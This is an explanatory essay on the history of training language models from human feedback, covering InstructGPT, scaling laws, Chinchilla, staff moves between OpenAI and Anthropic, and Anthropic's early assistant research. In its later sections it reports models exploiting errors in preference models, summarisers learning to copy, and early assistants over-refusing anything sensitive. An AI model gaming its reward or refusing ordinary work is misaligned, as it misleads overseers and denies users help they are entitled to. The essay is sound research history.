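OpenAI quickly rebuilt its work on human feedback. Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper while at DeepMind, joined OpenAI in early 2021, just as Anthropic's founders were leaving. He led a new Alignment team with Ryan Lowe, who had been in Reflection. The team published its best-known work in March 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a set of models fine-tuned from GPT-3.

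The 20 authors included four of the seven Reflection members who had written the summary paper, Long Ouyang, Wu, Lowe and Christiano. Askell was also an author. According to notes beside their names, she and Christiano did their work before leaving OpenAI, so the project probably began around the time of the split. Ouyang and colleagues also used Anthropic's definition of an aligned model as helpful, honest and harmless, which its staff had proposed a few months earlier.

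The team hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for their ability to spot harmful text, and trained the models in three stages.

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, most of which they had also written themselves. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers, so that it learned to imitate them.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers who had been trying out earlier versions of the models, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs to learn from. The team used the pairs to train a preference model with 6 billion parameters.
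3. The model from the first stage then answered about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to produce answers that the preference model scored highly.

The preference model gives each answer a number. The difference between two answers' numbers is the logarithm of the odds that a person will prefer the first. If the numbers are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. If the first is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the model so that it gives a high probability to the choices people made.

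In the third stage, a high score was not the only aim. The quantity to maximize was, in simplified form:

score − β × log(*P*new / *P*old) + γ × log *P*new(pretraining text)

Here *P*new is the probability that the model in training gives to a text, and *P*old is the probability that the first-stage model gives to the same text. The second term penalizes the new model more as it drifts further from the old one. Without it, the model could learn to produce strange text that the preference model scores highly but people would dislike. The third term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. β and γ set how much these two terms matter.

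The researchers added the third term because RLHF had made the models worse at some standard tests, such as answering questions about a passage and translating French into English. This effect is called an alignment tax. Mixing in pretraining text greatly reduced these declines, and the contractors liked the results just as much.

The contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was the same size, 85% of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of how to follow instructions, the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When a task called for answers based only on a supplied text, InstructGPT models made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, they produced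 about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. The researchers found no clear improvement on tests of social bias.

The researchers tested whether the models had merely learned the tastes of the 40 contractors who produced the training data. They hired a separate group who had produced none of it, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. A more serious limitation is that the contractors put helpfulness to the user first when they judged answers for training, even if the request was potentially harmful. Bai and colleagues thought this lack of harmlessness training was perhaps the main difference from Anthropic's own work.

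InstructGPT came out a month before Anthropic's first full RLHF paper, and OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI could therefore still do this research after Anthropic's founders left. After 2021 both companies continued the work OpenAI had begun, and more of the people with daily experience of it were at OpenAI.

### Superalignment and the moves of 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a more ambitious team, Superalignment, led by Leike and Sutskever. Its goal was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The main plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human researcher, and run many copies of it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then.

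The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had come second to products and that the team had at times struggled to get compute. He also said that people were "long overdue in getting incredibly serious about the implications of AGI." Dario Amodei had raised a similar worry with colleagues in 2019, that commercial pressure might override OpenAI's progress on safety.

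Sutskever started his own company, Safe Superintelligence. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead a team working on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily judge unaided) and on automating alignment research. This was close to what he had planned to do at OpenAI. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and InstructGPT co-author, joined Anthropic in August 2024 and stayed about six months.

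After Leike's move, three of the 2017 paper's six authors had worked at Anthropic, as had at least three of the 20 InstructGPT authors: Askell, Leike and Schulman. Some of the human-feedback expertise that OpenAI had kept or hired in 2021 therefore reached Anthropic three years after the company was founded. The founders didn't bring this expertise with them, although a company they had set up for this kind of research was an obvious place for Leike to go.

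Reporters sometimes overstated the flow of people from OpenAI to Anthropic. OODA Loop's *Why the OpenAI-to-Anthropic pipeline remains so strong* (2024) gives Durk Kingma, another OpenAI co-founder, as the latest example, but Kingma had left OpenAI in 2018 and had been at Google since.

OpenAI also lost policy staff. Miles Brundage, who had helped explain the staged release of GPT-2 and had stayed when Clark and Askell left, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team he had advised. In January 2026 Andrea Vallone moved to Anthropic's alignment team, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. At OpenAI she had founded the Model Policy research team and studied how models should respond to users who show signs of mental distress or emotional dependence.

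OpenAI has also recruited from Anthropic, hiring Dylan Scandinaro as its Head of Preparedness, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*. OpenAI has continued to do safety research. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*, a guide for trainee researchers who want to work with the company's staff, offers projects in interpretability and scalable oversight, which Anthropic also studies.

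## Why did the founders treat building larger models as safety work?

Most of the OpenAI authors who moved to Anthropic had worked on scaling, and the founders regarded that work as part of safety. In Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Dario Amodei said his group had held two beliefs more firmly than most of their colleagues. The first was that models would keep improving, almost without end, as developers put more compute into them. The second was that compute alone would not give a model its values, so alignment needed separate work.

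Jack Clark said in Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) that people who expect AI to become as smart as a person "can't help but be concerned" about safety. A researcher with that concern could still let others build large models, but the founders thought that safety researchers should build them too.

### The "Big Blob of Compute"

Amodei first noticed the effect of scale in late 2014, when he joined the Chinese search company Baidu to work on speech recognition. People in the field kept telling him that progress would need better algorithms. As a newcomer, he tried making the network bigger and giving it more data, and it kept getting better. He recalled in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024) that he hadn't measured this precisely and had thought it might be specific to speech recognition. Early results from OpenAI's GPT-1 persuaded him that language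 was the right area in which to try scaling, because the internet could supply trillions of words.

He set the idea down in a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he summarized years later in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). The memo's claim was that clever new techniques matter very little and that only a few things matter much. He thought he had listed seven:

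- the amount of compute
- the amount of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that stays useful however large the model gets, such as predicting the next word or reaching a goal by reinforcement learning
- two engineering conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable

Amodei dates the memo to 2017 but also says GPT-1 had just come out, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018. He may have meant the internal results. He recalled the list after reinforcement learning had become a large part of training, so he may have remembered it as neater than it was.

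GPT-2 turned the hunch into a conviction. OpenAI had trained GPT-1 on fiction, and its skill carried over poorly to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a much broader range of web pages and could pick up a pattern it had never seen. Given a list of houses with their floor areas and prices, it could estimate the next price, though not very well. Given five English sentences with French translations and a sixth in English, it attempted the French. The translation was terrible, Amodei admitted in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023). But he and his colleagues saw a skill that nobody had trained and that a larger model would probably have more of, while some people saw only a bot that translated badly. Even so, in 2019 he put the chance that scaling would go all the way at only about 50%.

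### The 2020 scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues replaced these impressions with measurements. They trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and recorded the loss of each. The shape of the network, such as whether it was deep or wide, hardly mattered. Size mattered a great deal, and the loss followed a simple formula:

L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076

L is the loss, averaged over tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that the model predicts. N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and the positions of words. Nc is a constant, about 8.8 × 10^13, which the researchers found by fitting the curve to their results. Its value depends on how the software splits text into tokens and has no fundamental meaning. The exponent, 0.076, determines how fast the loss falls as N grows. The formula assumes that the model has plenty of data and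 trains for as long as it keeps improving.

Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, since 2^−0.076 is about 0.95. A tenfold increase lowers it by about 16%, since 10^−0.076 is about 0.84. These percentages are the same for any starting size. The loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so it also gives the probability that the model typically assigns to the correct next token.

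| Parameters | Loss from the formula | Typical chance given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.83 | 1 in 17 |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 1 in 11 |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 1 in 7 |

The returns are small for the money, since halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. But the regularity of the trends impressed the founders. Earlier researchers had found similar curves, but Kaplan and colleagues found them for model size, data and compute together, and some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. They compared their equations to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking each molecule.

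No one had a good explanation for the pattern. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that it was "almost entirely an empirical fact". His guess is that language contains a few very common patterns and a long tail of rarer ones. A small network learns that a sentence needs a verb, a larger one learns which verbs make sense, and a still larger one learns how the sentences in a paragraph fit together. If the patterns become rarer gradually, with no sudden drops, performance will improve smoothly as networks grow.

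### What GPT-3 added

GPT-3 tested whether loss would keep following the predicted curve as compute increased. OpenAI gave the project, which Amodei led, 50% to 60% of its compute, according to Big Technology. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The loss stayed close to the curve over a further hundredfold increase in compute.

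They also measured how the lower loss affected performance on specific tasks. GPT-3 could often do a new task when given a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters, and larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4% with examples, about 18 points above the previous best. It could do some three-digit arithmetic and write news articles that people struggled to tell from human ones. It was still poor at some reading tests and at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Amodei was most surprised that it could write simple Python programs. Python made up perhaps 0.1% to 1% of its training data, and no one had made a special effort to include it, so he concluded that there was a lot of room to improve.

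### What Chinchilla corrected

Kaplan and colleagues had also advised developers to put most of any new compute into model size, and this advice was wrong. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so with a fixed amount of compute, doubling a model's size halves the amount of text it can train on. Under their recommendation, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data.

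Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a model should be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times the data. They traced part of Kaplan and colleagues' earlier error to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually reduce it during a run, and the loss is lowest when this schedule ends with the run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of every length, so training on less data looked less effective than it was. Most of their models were also very small.

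DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, and beat it on a wide range of tests. Chinchilla had 20 tokens of training text for each parameter, while GPT-3 had fewer than two. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) later reconstructed part of DeepMind's data and disputed the reported confidence intervals.

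Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a more realistic formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because no one can fully predict what a writer will put next. The 2020 formula has no such minimum, but Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trends had to level off, and guessed that the trends would fail at or before about a trillion parameters.

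The correction left the founders' general view mostly intact. More compute still lowered the loss, and Amodei's memo had listed data and length of training alongside compute. By 2023 Amodei was explaining the new rule himself. But "larger models" had become a misleading name for the program, since a smaller model with more training could be better than a larger one.

### Would forecasts make people take safety seriously?

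One founder said the scaling work was in OpenAI's safety team because good forecasts would help people take safety seriously. In the conversation Anthropic published, another said people would not worry about safety unless they first thought AI could become very powerful. In the mid-2010s many researchers did not think it could, and a smooth scaling curve was better evidence than a philosophical argument.

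The scaling curves predicted loss well. But legislators have no reason to care about loss, and Kaplan and colleagues had warned that its smooth decline "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". A developer could predict the loss of a model ten times larger without knowing whether it could write a convincing phishing email.

The 2020 scaling laws paper most obviously persuaded other developers. Its closing discussion recommends research on training bigger models and does not mention safety. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that, as a result of the paper, the field had been training larger and larger models. Amodei told the Future of Life Institute in 2022 that smooth scaling gives people a strong incentive to build, and the charge that the founders sped up competition starts from the same point. Governments did become interested. The founders recalled Vice President Kamala Harris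 telling them at the White House in 2023 that the administration had its eye on them. But ChatGPT had been out for months by then, and it probably did more than any graph to draw that interest. In February 2026 Amodei said that his biggest surprise of the past three years was how few people recognized how close very powerful AI was.

The forecasting argument also doesn't fully justify the founders' decision to build larger models. Kaplan and colleagues found their scaling laws with models no larger than GPT-2. Researchers could make forecasts from small models and check them against the large models that other companies were going to train anyway.

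### Did human feedback need more capable models?

In the same conversation, one founder said that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing ones weren't smart enough to learn from it. If a model writes only nonsense, it learns almost nothing when a person picks the better of two summaries. The founders also hoped that larger models would address a common worry at the time, that a powerful AI might not understand human values or even be able to communicate with people. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing would have absorbed much of what people know but rarely spell out, and feedback could then draw on it.

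"The whole reason" is too strong, since Brown and colleagues gave a different reason for building GPT-3 in 2020. Existing models needed thousands of labeled examples for each new task, and the researchers wanted a model that needed only a few, as people do. They did not fine-tune GPT-3 on human preferences or on anything else.

The more modest claim, that feedback works only above some level of ability, is much more plausible. But that level was not very high. OpenAI had already used human feedback on language models in 2019, before GPT-3 existed. Its contractors later preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model smaller than GPT-2 to those of the original GPT-3, so a small model with the right training was enough for following everyday instructions.

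Amodei's later version of the argument is stronger because it calls for increasingly capable models over time. He told Midha in 2023 that the best solutions to safety problems almost always involve AI itself. A model can judge another model's answers against written principles, which is the idea behind constitutional AI, or help explain the neurons of a weaker model. Models get better at this work as they get better at everything else. He contrasted this approach with theoretical safety research conducted apart from AI development, which in his view "hasn't been that successful", though he allowed that others might think this unfair.

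### Large models as a laboratory

The founders' main argument in 2022 was that large models already had some of the troubling properties of future AI, so researchers could study those properties before the stakes were high. One such property was open-endedness, which Amodei illustrated with cricket. Hundreds of users might talk to a model for days before anyone asked about cricket, and until then its developers wouldn't know whether its answers were sound or nonsense. They also wouldn't know how it would respond on many other subjects, including harmful ones such as neo-Nazism.

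Larger models also let researchers study sudden changes in ability. Amodei said that a model with 5 billion parameters always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion got 70% or 80% of such sums right. The loss fell smoothly as models grew, which is possible because it is an average over every kind of text, and sums are a tiny part of that text. People who worry about AI often fear that a system near human level could change very fast. Amodei thought the arithmetic case might be a small, safe example of such a change, in which researchers could see how much data it took and what happened inside the network.

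Some of the suddenness comes from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right 40% of the time, independently of the others. It will get the whole answer right only about 6% of the time, but if it improves to 90% per digit, that rises to about 73%. Steady progress on digits then looks like a leap in arithmetic. This weakens the example as evidence of a sudden change inside the model, but it matters less for safety, since an attacker also gains nothing from many dangerous tasks until every step works.

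A laboratory of this kind doesn't have to be the largest in the world. Amodei said that Anthropic needed models "reasonably close to state of the art" and shouldn't race ahead of other companies or stir up excitement about giant models. The need for large models also didn't in itself require a new company, because the founders already had such a laboratory at OpenAI. They had to build another because they left. OpenAI's customers could send prompts to GPT-3 and read its answers, but interpretability research requires access to a model's parameters. Building the replacement was expensive. Midha, an investor, remembered Amodei and Tom Brown calling about their plans and saying that they could get by with around 500, by which they meant $500 million and not the $500,000 he assumed.

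### Scaling as one ingredient

In a 2022 interview with Amodei, Lucas Perry raised the common criticism that scaling existing models was like adding fuel to a rocket, which doesn't aim it at the moon or help it land. Amodei partly agreed. He distinguished a crude scaling hypothesis, that a big enough language model would simply become AGI, from his own, that scale was the most important of several ingredients.

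He called the crude version possible but unlikely, for several reasons:

- Most people who write about chess online are amateurs, so a perfect imitation of the internet would play like one.
- Text leaves out many physical skills.
- Two or three sentences can decide the worth of a ten-page document, but next-word training counts every word equally.

He expected developers to add reinforcement learning, images and other kinds of data, and the use of software tools, and he expected each addition to work better at larger scale. He said that fuel and an engine are not enough for the rocket, but that escaping the Earth's gravity still matters most.

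This position is sensible but hard to prove wrong. Its supporters can count any successful new method as one of the other ingredients, and credit scaling if the method then improves with compute. The position would clearly fail only if models stopped improving with more compute whatever anyone added, or if a new method that used little compute outperformed them.

### Would lessons from today's models carry over?

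Perry also asked whether Anthropic was doing "prosaic alignment", alignment research that assumes future AI will be built much like today's. Amodei said he had never understood where the boundary was. A developer can combine a language model with a logic program, a code compiler or a search tool, and it is unclear when the result stops resembling today's systems.

A serious objection is that methods tuned on current models may fail on AI that works differently, and may fail when it matters most. Amodei replied that if future systems turned out to be very different, theorists working today would be at least as badly placed. He suspected that experiments on real systems would reveal general patterns more useful than speculation. This is a good answer to theorists who claim to have a better method, but it doesn't show that the experimental method is good enough, since both could fail.

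The founders' own laboratory argument makes the objection harder to answer. If abilities can appear suddenly, a method that works on every model so far may fail on the next one, even if the design is the same. Amodei accepted that no one should assume the future will resemble the past, but he hoped that watching several such changes would help researchers recognize the next one sooner.

A more practical objection is that much safety research doesn't need a frontier model. Amodei conceded much of this, saying that universities could do some interpretability work without large models and were good at inventing new methods. Anthropic's first interpretability paper studied networks of only one and two layers. The reply is that someone must check whether the findings hold in large models. Anthropic's team did this with the induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier passage like the current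 one and predicts that the text will continue the same way. This is a fair case for some safety researchers having large models, but not for most of them working at a company that trains such models.

### How the predictions had fared by 2026

The broad prediction has held up very well. In late 2024 Amodei said only "inductive inference" suggested the next two years would be like the previous ten, and models have kept improving since. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that pretraining was still producing gains and that reinforcement learning showed the same pattern, with scores on many tasks rising with the logarithm of training time. By then, AI was writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic, although he called this a weak measure of how much work it had taken over.

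His more specific claims from 2022 have held up too. Developers reached today's abilities by adding reinforcement learning and software tools and then scaling those up, rather than by enlarging GPT-3 alone. Costs also rose roughly as he expected. In 2023 he said the most expensive models cost about $100 million and would cost about $1 billion the next year, and in late 2024 he estimated that most leading companies were operating at around that level.

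The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, raised a doubt he attributed to Richard Sutton, whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" is a classic statement of the case for compute. As Patel put it, a system that learned as people do wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built exercises to learn to use a spreadsheet. Amodei agreed that there was a puzzle, because models train on trillions of words and no person hears that many. He guessed that it wouldn't matter in practice, and suggested that training is partly like a person's learning and partly like the evolution that shaped the brain.

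He had also bet in 2022 that the design of AI systems wouldn't need to change much, and so far it hasn't. Developers still pretrain a large network on text and then apply reinforcement learning, so the objection that alignment methods might fail on a very different kind of AI hasn't really been tested yet.

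## How did training from human feedback carry over?

Anthropic's staff adopted OpenAI's procedure for training on human preferences almost unchanged. OpenAI's researchers had applied it to one task at a time, most successfully to summarizing Reddit posts. Anthropic's researchers wanted to use it to train a single assistant that would help with any written request but refuse to help with harm.

### How RLHF works

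After any initial fine-tuning, RLHF has three steps. People compare a model's answers, researchers train a preference model to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that the preference model scores highly. The preference model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score for a whole answer.

People compare answers more consistently than they rate them. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good workers used the scale differently from one another, and the ratings drifted as the model changed.

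The preference model turns scores into predictions in the same way that chess ratings predict the results of games. If *r*A and *r*B are the scores of two answers, then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*B − *r*A))

The loss on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the preference model gave to the person's actual choice. This works out as:

loss = log(1 + e^(*r*rejected − *r*chosen))

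If A scores 1 point more than B, its predicted chance of being chosen is about 73%. If the person chooses A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap slightly. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction almost three times as hard. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 points to every score would not change it.

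In the third step, training maximizes the score minus the drift penalty that OpenAI later kept for InstructGPT:

R = *r* − β × log(*P*new / *P*old)

*P*new and *P*old are again the probabilities that the new and original models give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, an answer loses 0.3 points if the new model is 20 times as likely as the original to produce it.

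The preference model has learned only from answers like the original model's, and its scores for very different text mean little. When the researchers removed the penalty from a model rewarded for positive sentiment, it wrote gibberish full of phrases like "easily easily easily!" They also worked out what perfect training with the penalty would produce:

*P*best(answer) ∝ *P*old(answer) × e^(*r*/β)

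If β is 0.1 and one answer scores 1 point higher than another, ideal training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^10, or about 22,000, even if the preference model gave the extra point by mistake. Real training runs stop short of this ideal, but the formula shows why small flaws in a preference model can have large effects.

### OpenAI's experiments, 2017 to 2020

Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. A person needed three to five seconds to pick the better clip. On eight robot tasks, a system trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as one trained on the tasks' own scoring rules.

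People made 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games, and the system's results were uneven. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than a system trained with the same kind of algorithm on the real score, because people gave it credit for any progress towards passing a car. In Q*bert, it never got beyond the first level.

The method was most useful where no scoring rule existed. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. But feedback had to continue during training. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start, one Pong player learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly.

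Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to language in 2019, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. People chose the best of four continuations of a passage from a book. For two styles, cheerful and vividly descriptive, training on 5,000 choices was enough that people preferred the new model's writing to the original's at least 86% of the time. For cheerfulness, they also preferred it 77% of the time to the writing of a model trained with an automatic detector of positive reviews.

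The method worked less well on summaries. After training on 60,000 of the workers' choices, the model had mostly learned to copy. It lifted whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles, yet the workers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. The researchers had wanted good summaries, but they suspected that some workers were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. Copying did keep the summaries accurate, and the researchers found no errors in 29 of 30 news summaries, compared with 19 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human summaries.

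A programming error in the same project showed that the procedure itself guarantees little about how a model will behave. The error reversed the signs of both the score and the penalty, so training pushed the model toward low-scoring text that was still fluent English. The workers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

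A year later, the Reflection team's summarization project addressed the problem with the workers' judgments. Stiennon and colleagues sent the workers comparisons in large batches instead of a continuous stream, which made quality easier to check. They also trained the workers closely and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The workers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

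People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the original human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. They preferred those of a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback about 70% of the time, or about 65% after the researchers allowed for its longer summaries. This larger model also summarized news articles well, although it had trained only on Reddit posts.

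Stiennon and colleagues then deliberately pushed the method too far by training a series of models against an early preference model, with weaker and weaker penalties for drifting from the starting model. People liked the summaries more after light training, but as training got heavier, they liked them less even though the predicted quality kept rising. Eventually the preference model's scores ran opposite to human judgment.

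They saw this research as preparation for more serious cases. A false summary does little damage and is easy to spot, they wrote, but more powerful systems would probably make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. The people they thanked for training and evaluating the pretrained models that Reflection fine-tuned included Tom Brown and Ben Mann, who both later went to Anthropic.

### From summaries to a general assistant

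Askell and colleagues used no reinforcement learning in Anthropic's first alignment paper. They studied how well simpler methods worked and how well models of different sizes could learn human preferences. Jared Kaplan, who had led OpenAI's study of scaling laws, conceived and led the project.

They argued that most alignment research had dealt with specialized systems, isolated sub-problems or theory because there was no general-purpose AI to study before large language models. An assistant that would answer any question could fail in many ways, and people could test for all of them. Aligning it would give researchers a baseline for studying stronger systems, while persistent failure would be a reason for more caution.

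They set three criteria for such an assistant:

- A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for details it needs, and suggests a better approach when a request is ill-informed.
- An honest one gives accurate information and is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. It is also honest about its own abilities.
- A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language, refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care with sensitive advice.

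"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. It discussed "handleable" as a possible fourth criterion, meaning that the assistant responds to correction and carries out instructions as people intended. The paper described the criteria as vague and potentially conflicting, and it left open whose interests an assistant should serve when people disagree.

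#### The prompt and context distillation

The first method was a long prompt. Kaplan and Catherine Olsson wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. These preceded each real conversation, and the model continued in the same manner. None of the examples showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but prompted models often avoided harmful behavior.

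The researchers tested seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. For one test they wrote about 200 pairs of answers and checked whether each model favored the better one. The prompt improved the results, and larger models did better. Larger models also wrote more toxic text without the prompt, but with it toxicity tended to fall as size increased.

A long prompt takes up space that the model could use for the conversation, and the model has to process it each time. Context distillation avoids both costs by training a model to behave as if it had read the prompt. If C is the prompt and X is other text, the loss is:

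L = D(*p*original(X given C) ‖ *p*new(X))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero only when they are the same. The new model gets X without the prompt and learns to match the original model's predictions with the prompt.

Context distillation differs from fine-tuning on the prompt itself. Suppose the prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model given this prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list learns to predict text like the list, so it doesn't predict that a new passage will open with 64. Context distillation trains a model to behave as if it had been given the prompt. It worked about as well as the prompt on many tests, though people comparing the two preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time.

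The prompt imposed an alignment tax on small models, which became worse at writing Python programs, apparently because they had trouble processing the long text. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters wrote better programs with the prompt. However, models of every size did slightly worse on a test of predicting a passage's last word. These results suggest that the tax is low for large models, at least for an intervention as mild as a prompt.

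#### Ranked and binary preferences

Askell and colleagues also tested learning from comparisons against imitation learning, a simpler method that trains a model only on good examples. Whether the added complexity was worthwhile depended on the kind of task.

Preference models did little better than imitation learning on binary tasks, such as judging whether a program passes its tests or whether an action is morally acceptable. They did far better on tasks with many degrees of quality, such as summarization, which was tested using data from Stiennon and colleagues. Their advantage on these tasks often grew with model size. A likely reason is that imitation learning must either discard everything but the best examples or copy mediocre ones, while a preference model also learns from what people rejected.

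The distinction is less certain than this suggests. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had recently found a clearer benefit over imitation on math problems, whose answers are either right or wrong, using thousands of times less training data. Askell and colleagues suggested that their models had already been trained on so much Python that imitation was unusually hard to beat.

Human comparisons are expensive, so the researchers first trained preference models on about 8 million pairs from public websites, such as more and less popular answers on Stack Exchange, and Wikipedia pages before and after an editor removed vandalism. Large models then needed fewer human comparisons to learn a new task. Oddly, labeling each item good or bad worked better than teaching the model which of two was better. The researchers thought the model had to partly unlearn a detailed ranking from one website before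 learning the next task, and a small experiment with made-up symbols supported this.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Bai and colleagues carried out the full RLHF procedure in April 2022. Workers held open-ended conversations with a 52-billion-parameter model and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations, they asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In others, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* reply. The researchers reversed those choices for training.

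The researchers let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. About 20 workers produced most of the data, and the researchers assessed them mainly on the quality of their writing. The workers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in the summary project. The researchers had checked the work less closely to get more varied conversations, and they hoped that the number of judgments would make up for the noise in them.

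Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. For example, refusing to help someone rob a bank is harmless but unhelpful. A preference model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Training on both kinds of data largely solved the problem for large preference models. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but only 1.5% in the largest.

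The conflict returned in the third step. Early assistants gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Refusing is easier to learn than being helpful, and it already scores well on harmful requests. The data collection made this worse because workers in red-teaming mode always continued with the worse reply, so the preference model's training data contained many bad answers and almost no sophisticated good ones. The researchers wanted what they called a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts, and planned to have workers choose the best reply in future.

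#### Weekly updates

As an assistant improves, its answers become less like the ones the preference model was trained on. The researchers therefore had the workers talk to the newest assistants and compare their answers, then used these comparisons to train new preference models and assistants. They did this about once a week for roughly five weeks. To test whether newer data helped, rather than just more data, they trained two assistants on the same number of comparisons. The workers preferred the one whose data included conversations with the newer models.

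Updating did not remove the risk that an assistant would learn to exploit errors in its preference model. The researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and trained an assistant against only one of them. The two preference models gave the assistant similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training scored it higher, which suggests that the assistant was exploiting errors specific to that model. Larger preference models were harder to exploit.

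#### Reward and the square root of divergence

Bai and colleagues also noticed that, for much of the training, the gain in score was roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence between the new assistant and the original. If a divergence of 4 brought a gain of 1 point, a divergence of 16 would bring a gain of about 2.

They offered an explanation from calculus. If training changes the model by a small amount *d*, the score rises roughly in proportion to *d*, because the original model was not already at its best possible score. The divergence is zero when the models are identical and can never be negative, so zero is its minimum. Near a smooth minimum, a curve rises with the square of the distance, so the divergence grows roughly as *d*². The rise in score is therefore roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence.

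If the pattern is reliable, developers could use it to predict how far a model must change to reach a given score. The researchers also conjectured that a departure from the pattern might indicate that a model is learning something new instead of favoring things it could already do. The explanation for the pattern holds only for small changes, and some small models trained unstably and did not follow it.

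#### Did the training make models less able?

Training from human feedback made Anthropic's small models much worse on standard tests, but those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on most of them. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, a larger model that lost some ability until its developers mixed pretraining text into the training. But the companies used different tests, and Anthropic's didn't include translation, one of the skills that had declined in InstructGPT. The workers slightly preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers, though the researchers warned that many of the writers' questions were easy.

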